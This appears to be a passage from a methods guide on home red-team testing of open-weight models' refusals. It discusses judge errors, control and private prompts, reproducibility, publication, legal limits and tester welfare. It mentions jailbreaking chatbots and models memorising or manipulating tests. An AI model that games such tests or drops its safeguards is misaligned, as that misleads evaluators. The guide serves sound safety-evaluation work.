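In the top row, the distilled model looks clearly worse. The human reviewer then reads the 60 flagged outputs in random order, without the models' names, and overturns 4 of Llama 3.3's flags and 12 of the distilled model's, perhaps because the judge mistook long, cautious reasoning for help. This halves the gap between the models, and its interval now includes zero. The reviewer also checks 100 of the 340 unflagged outputs and finds no mistakes, but there could still be up to about ten missed unsafe outputs among the 340.

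If the tester decided beforehand to judge the claim by the human-checked difference, the conclusion is that this test could not distinguish the models. Without that commitment, the tester might be tempted to publish the top row instead. Detecting a true difference between rates of 9 and 13 per cent would take about 960 prompts per model with independent samples, or around 590 with the same overlap between the models as in the invented data. The any-of-5 row is the least reliable because it has no human check and the judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated tries.

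### Harmless and private prompts

The 100 harmless requests show whether a model refuses everything, as gpt-oss-20b nearly did in ADL's test. They should cover the same subjects as the harmful requests, as those in the Artificial Analysis index do. For example, a request for help secretly following a former partner could be matched with a request for help noticing a stalker. A model that refuses both is probably refusing because of the topic.

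Controls also expose faults in the set-up. If the template is wrong, the replies to the harmless requests will be garbled too, and the tester can fix it before drawing conclusions about safety. It is best to catch such faults in a trial run with about 20 spare prompts, which the tester then discards.

Private prompts guard against a different problem, which is that a model may have trained on the test. In August 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the aim is to limit models' opportunities to memorize or manipulate the tests. The programme starts with image analysis in fields such as quantum science (Bordoloi 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*), so it does not yet help anyone testing refusals.

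In the home comparison, the tester could take 100 of the 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, leaving out the copyright category, and write the other 100. Neither model can have trained on requests written in 2026, because Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek released the distilled model a month later. A model that did much better on the HarmBench half might have been trained on those requests, although the two halves could also differ in difficulty.

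Running the models locally keeps the new prompts private, but sending the outputs to a hosted judge would reveal them, which is another reason to use an open-weight judge. The tester can also publish a hash of the prompt file before the test. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash to check that nobody changed the prompts after the results came in.

### Four recommendations for a lone tester

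Chouldechova and colleagues end their paper with four recommendations for anyone who wants to compare attack success rates. The first is to define what the test measures, which the threat model does. The second is to make sure the rates are comparable quantities. They note that nobody would accept a medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Comparing an any-of-K rate for one model with a one-shot rate for the other is the same mistake.

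The third is to check that a compliant answer to each prompt would break the rule. One person can read 200 prompts in an evening and remove those that a reasonable person would be happy to see answered. A friend who reads the list independently will probably catch a few more.

The fourth is to measure the judge's errors separately for each model and correct the rates if the errors differ. This is the hardest for someone working alone. The reviewer's 160 readings in the worked example did this on a small scale. They were enough to overturn the invented result, but they can't show where a second reviewer would disagree. Estimating the judge's error rates precisely enough for a statistical correction would take several hundred labelled outputs per model.

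Detailed logs let other people run analyses that the tester could not. Chouldechova and colleagues found that earlier papers often defined the attack success rate ambiguously and left its calculation out of the published code. They had to run their own experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. A log with one line per output, listing the prompt's number, the seed, the settings, the judge's label and the human label, would let others recompute every figure in the table.

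### Repeating a run and reproducing a finding

Repeating a run means getting the same text again from the same file, prompt and settings. A finding is reproduced when testers reach the same conclusion with a different set-up, such as new prompts and a different judge.

Kaya's small models repeated their replies exactly at a temperature of 0, but models often don't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab sent one harmless request 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that.

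Replies can vary because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and every later token then builds on different text. One user's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the fastest version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar mode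 for SGLang, another program for running models, with an average slowdown of about 34 per cent. SGLang also accepts a fixed seed for each request, which makes replies repeatable at higher temperatures too.

A home tester who sends one request at a time avoids the variation caused by processing several requests together, but results can still differ between runs. By default, llama.cpp's server saves time by reusing its work on the previous prompt when the next one begins the same way. Debian warns that this can change the results, so the tester should turn it off. A different graphics card or software version may also change the results, so someone with another computer may be unable to repeat the run exactly, even with the full log.

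An exact repeat confirms that the log is complete, but it also repeats every mistake in the prompts and the judge. A second tester who writes 200 new requests to fit the same threat model, uses another judge and finds a similar gap provides much better evidence. Fraser and colleagues similarly distinguish rerunning a benchmark on one model from repeating the training with new random seeds. Outsiders can't repeat the training here, so even a well-reproduced result might not hold for distillation in general.

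### Publishing the prompts, and what the law allows

Publishing everything makes a test easiest for others to check, but a full record could contain working instructions for harm and the wordings that produced them. Publication would also make the private prompts useless, since developers could train on them.

Testers of hosted models can report a weakness privately so that the company can fix it. Valen Tagliabue, who specialises in breaking through chatbots' safeguards, does this when he succeeds, according to LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, a Greek article based on a Guardian interview. A private report helps less with open weights, because the developer can use it to improve only the next model.

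A reasonable compromise is to publish the threat model, the settings, the judge's instructions, the harmless prompts and the log, with reference numbers replacing the harmful text. Requests from HarmBench can keep that collection's own numbers. The tester can withhold the newly written requests and the unsafe outputs but share them with researchers who ask. Readers can then check the arithmetic, though they have to trust the labels on text they can't see.

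Some outputs may be illegal to create or keep, and the rules differ between countries. Canada's criminal law on sexual material about children covers written text as well as images. In the United Kingdom, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. A hobbyist should not assume that curiosity is a reasonable excuse. A lone tester should leave out any category where a successful request would produce unlawful material, and state that the results do not cover it. Companies and government institutes with legal advice can test those categories.

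### The tester's own welfare

Reading unsafe outputs for hours can also harm the tester. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares testers with content moderators, who review disturbing material for online platforms. It cites a survey in which 93.1 per cent of 188 moderators had persistent moderate to severe distress. Testers also help create the material, often by playing a malicious character. The paper cites interviews in which testers described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, although they knew they were talking to software. Tagliabue told the Guardian that he felt euphoric after manipulating a chatbot into ignoring its rules and was crying on his terrace the next day.

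It is unclear how common such reactions are. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on them, and Pendse and colleagues note that the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study felt positively about the work. People who find the work upsetting may also be the most likely to speak about it.

A fixed design probably spares the tester some of this, compared with improvised role-play. The software sends the requests, the judge model reads the 2,200 outputs first, and the person reads about 160. They can read those in short sittings and drop categories they know will distress them, provided they decide this before the first run and report it. Moderators and professional testers often have colleagues to talk to, but someone testing at home may have nobody, which is a good reason to involve a second reader.

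### Tools and standards in 2026

Official guidance covers parts of this design but mostly doesn't cover testing for unsafe outputs. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that explicitly excludes adversarial testing, even automated tests of refusals, and leaves out how to build an evaluation and interpret its results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for making automated tests valid and reproducible, and describes consistent practice as only beginning to emerge. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, which offers organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments that a company could adapt more easily than a hobbyist.

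The most useful of these documents for the analysis is a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). It recommends statistical models that estimate both how hard each question is and how well each AI model does, so that a tester can use several outputs per prompt without treating them as independent. Keller and colleagues demonstrated the approach on 22 AI models and three tests of knowledge and reasoning. It would also suit the five outputs per prompt in the home comparison.

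Free software can automate much of the testing. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs prompt sets and logs every output. NVIDIA's garak sends a model a large library of prepared attacks, and Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Testers still have to choose the threat model and design the test themselves rather than rely on the tools' default settings.

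ian's *How to Red Team an Ollama Model* (2024), a guide to Promptfoo's testing program, shows the danger of copying an example. The program writes the prompts, runs them on a home copy of Llama 3.2 and grades the replies, all from a short settings file. The sample file asks for five tests per category and caps each reply at 150 tokens. Five clean results would still be consistent with an unsafe rate of up to 45 per cent, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B would often still be reasoning when it reached the cap, so the grader would never see its answer.
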